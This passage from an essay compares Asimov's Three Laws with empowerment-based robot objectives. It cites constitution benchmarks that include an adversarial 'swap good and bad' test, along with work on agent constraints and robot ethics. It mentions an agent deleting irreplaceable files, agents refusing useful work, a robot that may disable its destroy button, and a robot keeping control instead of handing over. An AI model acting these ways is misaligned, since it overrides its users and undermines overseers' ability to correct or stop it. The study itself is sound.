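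The ambiguity returns when the designer connects the formula to sensors. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post by a rescue-robot researcher, describes somebody telling the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was actually avoiding heat sources. An empowerment robot with the same detector might mistake a radiator for a person whose freedom it should protect, and ignore a person in thick insulated clothing, however carefully its designer had ranked the terms.

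### Testing the laws as written instructions

In 2009, roboticists dismissed building Asimov's laws into robots because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have weakened this objection, since a designer can now put the laws in a model's instructions. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in two 2025 papers, using the term "constitution" for a set of written rules.

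*SciFi-Benchmark* used a language model to recall decisions by machines in 824 works and turn them into questions with several possible answers. Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions as desirable or not. The main scores use the 189 answers they all agreed on. These questions came from six works, including "Runaround" itself.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used a broader set of questions called the ASIMOV Benchmark. It includes dilemmas, everyday scenes edited to look dangerous, and situations based on injury reports from American hospitals. For example, a robot chef has to judge an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

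In both tests, the researchers asked a model with a constitution whether an action violated it, and a model without one whether the action was desirable. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution it had. The scores below show how often answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels.

| Rules | *SciFi-Benchmark*, normal | *SciFi-Benchmark*, adversary | Sermanet and colleagues, normal | Sermanet and colleagues, adversary |
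|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Hippocratic oath (modern version) | 93.7% | 64.6% | 85.6% | 58.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 91.0% | 76.7% | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Generated constitution with the best average | 91.5% | 92.3% | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The Three Laws did well for a text of 370 characters. In the normal version of *SciFi-Benchmark*, the half-point gap between them and the best generated constitution is one answer in 189. The generated constitutions pulled ahead in the adversary version, but each is about 300,000 characters long. *SciFi-Benchmark* suggests that detailed rules leave a corrupted model less room for interpretation. For instance, a model would read a rule against leaving a fenced area the same way whatever it thinks is good.

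The first row exaggerates the benefit of laws, because the model without rules answered a vaguer question. A fairer comparison may be with a one-line constitution called "You Decide", which scored 76.1 per cent in the normal version of the ASIMOV Benchmark and 29.9 per cent in the adversary version. The benefit also depends on the model. Adding the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score on the injury questions from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6 to 92.0. Both models are now more than two years old.

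Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot following the First Law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. They had a model amend the laws to deal with such cases, for instance by telling the robot to minimise harm. These amendments made the laws less reliable overall. After ten rounds, the laws' normal score had fallen from 85.1 to 81.5 per cent and their adversary score from 65.1 to 54.0 per cent.

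These results provide little evidence about an empowerment ranking. A language model interprets "harm" using what people have written about it, whereas an empowerment calculation uses only the actions and sensors in its model. The questions also require a yes or no about one action at a time, but the problem with strict priority arises when a robot compares two acceptable actions that differ by a hundredth of a bit. The scores also compare whole sets of rules. To measure the effect of the order, a researcher would have to test the same model with the three laws shuffled, or without their exception clauses.

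Written rules could still be useful alongside an empowerment objective. Sermanet and colleagues proposed but did not build a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction against a constitution before it reaches the robot's body. It could block a painful action that an empowerment calculation scores as harmless.

### A First Law that a program can check

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make the First Law precise enough for software agents. In their example, a user tells an agent to free disk space and it deletes irreplaceable files. They accepted Asimov's view that avoiding harm should come before obedience, and asked how a program could do this without an impractical amount of computation.

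They replaced "harm" with two kinds of constraint, each applied to a condition that the user specifies:

- **Dont-disturb:** if the condition holds when the agent receives the order, no step of its plan may break it. This outranks the order.
- **Restore:** the agent may break the condition while working, but must put things right by the end unless the order itself prevents this. This ranks below the order.

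Suppose the user forbids the agent to delete any file that has no backup. If the agent runs short of disk space, it can copy a file to tape and then delete it. If it has no tape and can free the space only by deleting such files, it must refuse. A restore constraint suits smaller matters, such as compressing files again after searching them.

The ranking is strict, but as with Asimov's First Law, it leaves room for lower terms such as orders because many plans satisfy the constraints. Weld and Etzioni's agent accepts any plan that achieves the goal within the constraints. They deliberately did not require the best plan, partly because an agent might have to examine every plan to find it.

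A designer could apply their first constraint to human empowerment. Suppose it requires a person to have at least 2.9 bits. A person in a corridor with 2.32 bits doesn't meet this condition at the start, so the robot isn't required to do the impossible. But the robot could then take away all 2.32 bits without breaking the rule. The designer can prevent this with a separate constraint for each tenth of a bit. The person in the corridor meets the 2.3-bit constraint, so the robot may not reduce their empowerment below that level.

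The restore constraint suggests treating temporary losses of human empowerment differently from permanent ones. A robot mopping a corridor has to block it for a minute. If avoiding every loss of human empowerment outranked its orders, it could never mop. With a restore constraint, it could block the corridor provided it cleared the way afterwards. The designer would need an exception for emergencies, since blocking the corridor for even a minute could be dangerous in a fire.

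The method assumes that the agent has complete information and that nothing else changes the world. Neither is true in a house, so under the constraint, losses that people cause themselves would count against the robot. Comparing the plan with doing nothing avoids this, but requires the robot to forecast what the person will do.

Weld and Etzioni had more trouble with the inaction clause. An agent that tried to prevent people from harming themselves wouldn't know what they were trying to achieve, so it might tidy away things they were still using. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. This objection applies fully to a robot that maximises human empowerment, which could ignore a request to wash the dishes and search the house for closed doors to open instead.

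### Where the robot's job goes

Clarke also argued that the behaviour in Asimov's stories requires laws that Asimov never wrote. He added one that requires a robot to do the job its makers programmed it for, and others for robots that supervise other robots. A "Procreation Law" forbids a robot to help make any robot that isn't subject to the laws. His extended set has seven laws, and he warned that the added complexity would create new problems.

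The Three Laws don't require a robot to do its job, and this omission is a serious problem for a strict empowerment ranking. Clarke added that duty below self-preservation. If a designer did the same, the job would affect a decision only when two options tied on human, transfer and robot empowerment, so a robot vacuum cleaner would hardly ever clean. A designer can avoid this by setting minimum levels for human and transfer empowerment and ranking the job above robot empowerment.

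The Procreation Law exposes another gap, which is that a ranking governs only the robot that computes it. If that robot helps to build a second robot that lacks the ranking, the formula penalizes this only if the forward model predicts that the second robot will reduce somebody's empowerment.

Software can still follow a strict ranking. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a program that used Asimov's laws to choose among a robot's possible tasks, such as different ways to intercept a person heading for danger. Under each law, one task could be better than, worse than or as good as another. An automated check covered every combination of these comparisons for two or three tasks. It confirmed, for example, that the program chose a task that violated the Third Law only if every alternative violated the First or Second.

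The check treats a tie as one of three ordinary possibilities, so a program that ranked empowerment values could pass it yet almost never use its lower-ranked terms. Dennis and Fisher add that they verified only that the program followed the ranking, not that the ranking matched what the people concerned valued.

They illustrate the difference with a smart home that had to evacuate people from a fire in the dark. Its designers gave the people's safety a value of 10 and the electricity for the lights a value of −1. The system also followed a rule against using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People needed light to leave, but switching on the lights counted as a bad effect, so the system ruled out the evacuation. The designers had not foreseen this, although the example looked straightforward. An absolute rule let a trivial bad effect override people's safety, much as strict priority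 lets a trivial gain override a robot's survival. A designer therefore needs to test specific scenarios as well as check that the software follows its rules.

### Who is responsible, and who takes over

Other critics think the laws address the wrong party. According to Langman, Capicotto and colleagues (2021), in *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, Robin Murphy and David Woods objected that the laws make robots solely responsible for human safety. They also objected that the laws don't explain how a robot should interpret orders, and that they ignore how many robots have no means of protecting themselves. Their three replacement laws, published in 2009, make these demands:

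1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the first two laws.

The first objection applies to any objective, however good its ranking. An empowerment term can make a hospital robot keep out of a patient's way, but somebody still has to decide whether the robot should be on the ward and take responsibility for that decision.

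Transfer empowerment handles the demand about roles poorly, because it rewards a consistent response to anybody the robot counts. A hospital robot should stop for any visitor who raises a hand, but should hand over medicines only to staff. The designer has to specify those roles separately, because transfer empowerment gives the same score to any two people who can make the robot do the same number of things.

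Murphy and Woods's requirement of a smooth handover supports ranking or weighting transfer empowerment above robot empowerment. Suppose an operator takes over the steering of a robot on the open grid. Robot empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to zero, while transfer empowerment from the human to the robot rises from zero to 2.32 bits. With a weight of 0.3 on transfer empowerment and 0.2 on robot empowerment, handing over control raises the total by 0.23. If the weights are reversed, handing over lowers the total by the same amount, so the robot keeps control.

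The handover may still not be smooth, because the calculation assumes the simulated human can use every available action immediately, while a real operator needs time to understand the situation. A robot two steps from a wall could hand over control and compute high transfer empowerment, even though the operator needs three steps to react and will hit the wall. The designer can correct this by changing the forward model so that the human's actions have no effect for the first three steps. The robot then has a reason to stop before handing over, or to hand over earlier.

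### Whether the robot may come last

Murphy and Woods kept self-protection at the bottom of their list. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson's *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* objects that this ranking could leave a robot defenceless against harmful orders. She draws on Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which a robot called Andrew wins his legal freedom and seeks to be recognised as human. In one scene, two young men order him to stand on his head and then discuss making him take himself apart. The Second Law would require him to obey, because it outranks the Third Law's requirement that he protect himself.

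Anderson asks whether Andrew has the characteristics that philosophers have thought necessary for moral standing, such as the ability to suffer, self-awareness and the ability to act on moral reasons. If he does, it is wrong to force him to live by principles that make him a slave. She also argues that the laws are unsatisfactory whether or not a robot has moral standing. She adapts Immanuel Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people, so laws that let anyone abuse a humanlike robot could be bad for humans too.

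An empowerment ranking would treat Andrew a little better than the laws do. Dismantling him would reduce both transfer and robot empowerment to zero, so he would refuse an order to take himself apart unless obeying increased some human's empowerment. But this protects him only as a receiver of human signals. Heitzig and Potham's robot may disable its destroy button for a similar reason, so the protection is a doubtful gain for human control. Andrew might also still obey an order to stand on his head, because humiliation doesn't reduce empowerment.

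The opposing view is that a robot is a tool and has no interests for a ranking to neglect. A group convened by two British research councils published the *Principles of Robotics* in 2011, which describe robots as tools, products and manufactured artefacts. Under these principles, humans are the responsible agents, somebody should be legally responsible for every robot, and a robot's design should not exploit vulnerable users by hiding that it is a machine. On this view, Asimov was wrong to write laws for robots instead of for the people who make and use them.

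There is a strong case for treating the robots that Salge and Polani had in mind as tools. A designer who gives a low weight to the robot arm's 23.3 bits wrongs nobody, and treating the arm as a holder of interests could let a manufacturer shift blame onto it. But the *Principles* cover only how to treat robots that are tools. They don't show that a robot could never be more than a tool, and a machine like Andrew would need a different argument.

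Clarke made a related complaint that the laws' "frame of reference is explicitly human", which leaves out animals, plants and any other intelligent life. An empowerment objective can include a dog, since a dog acts and perceives, but it would leave out a tree. Computing a creature's empowerment also doesn't settle how much the creature matters.

Empowerment measures control, not welfare, so ranking a robot's empowerment low would not necessarily wrong the robot, even if it has moral standing. A parent who locks the medicine cabinet reduces a child's options without treating the child's welfare as less important than anyone else's. A designer could likewise limit a robot's control because a powerful robot is dangerous, and still owe it protection from suffering, if it can suffer. Raising the weight on robot empowerment would not provide that protection, since a robot could have every option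 available and still be miserable.

Andrew's choice at the end of the story shows how widely control and interests can diverge. He arranges for his brain to decay so that he will die, because people will not accept an immortal robot as human. He considers this worthwhile, even though his empowerment will fall to zero. A robot that put its own empowerment first would not make that choice, and a person who ranked Andrew's empowerment first would try to stop him.
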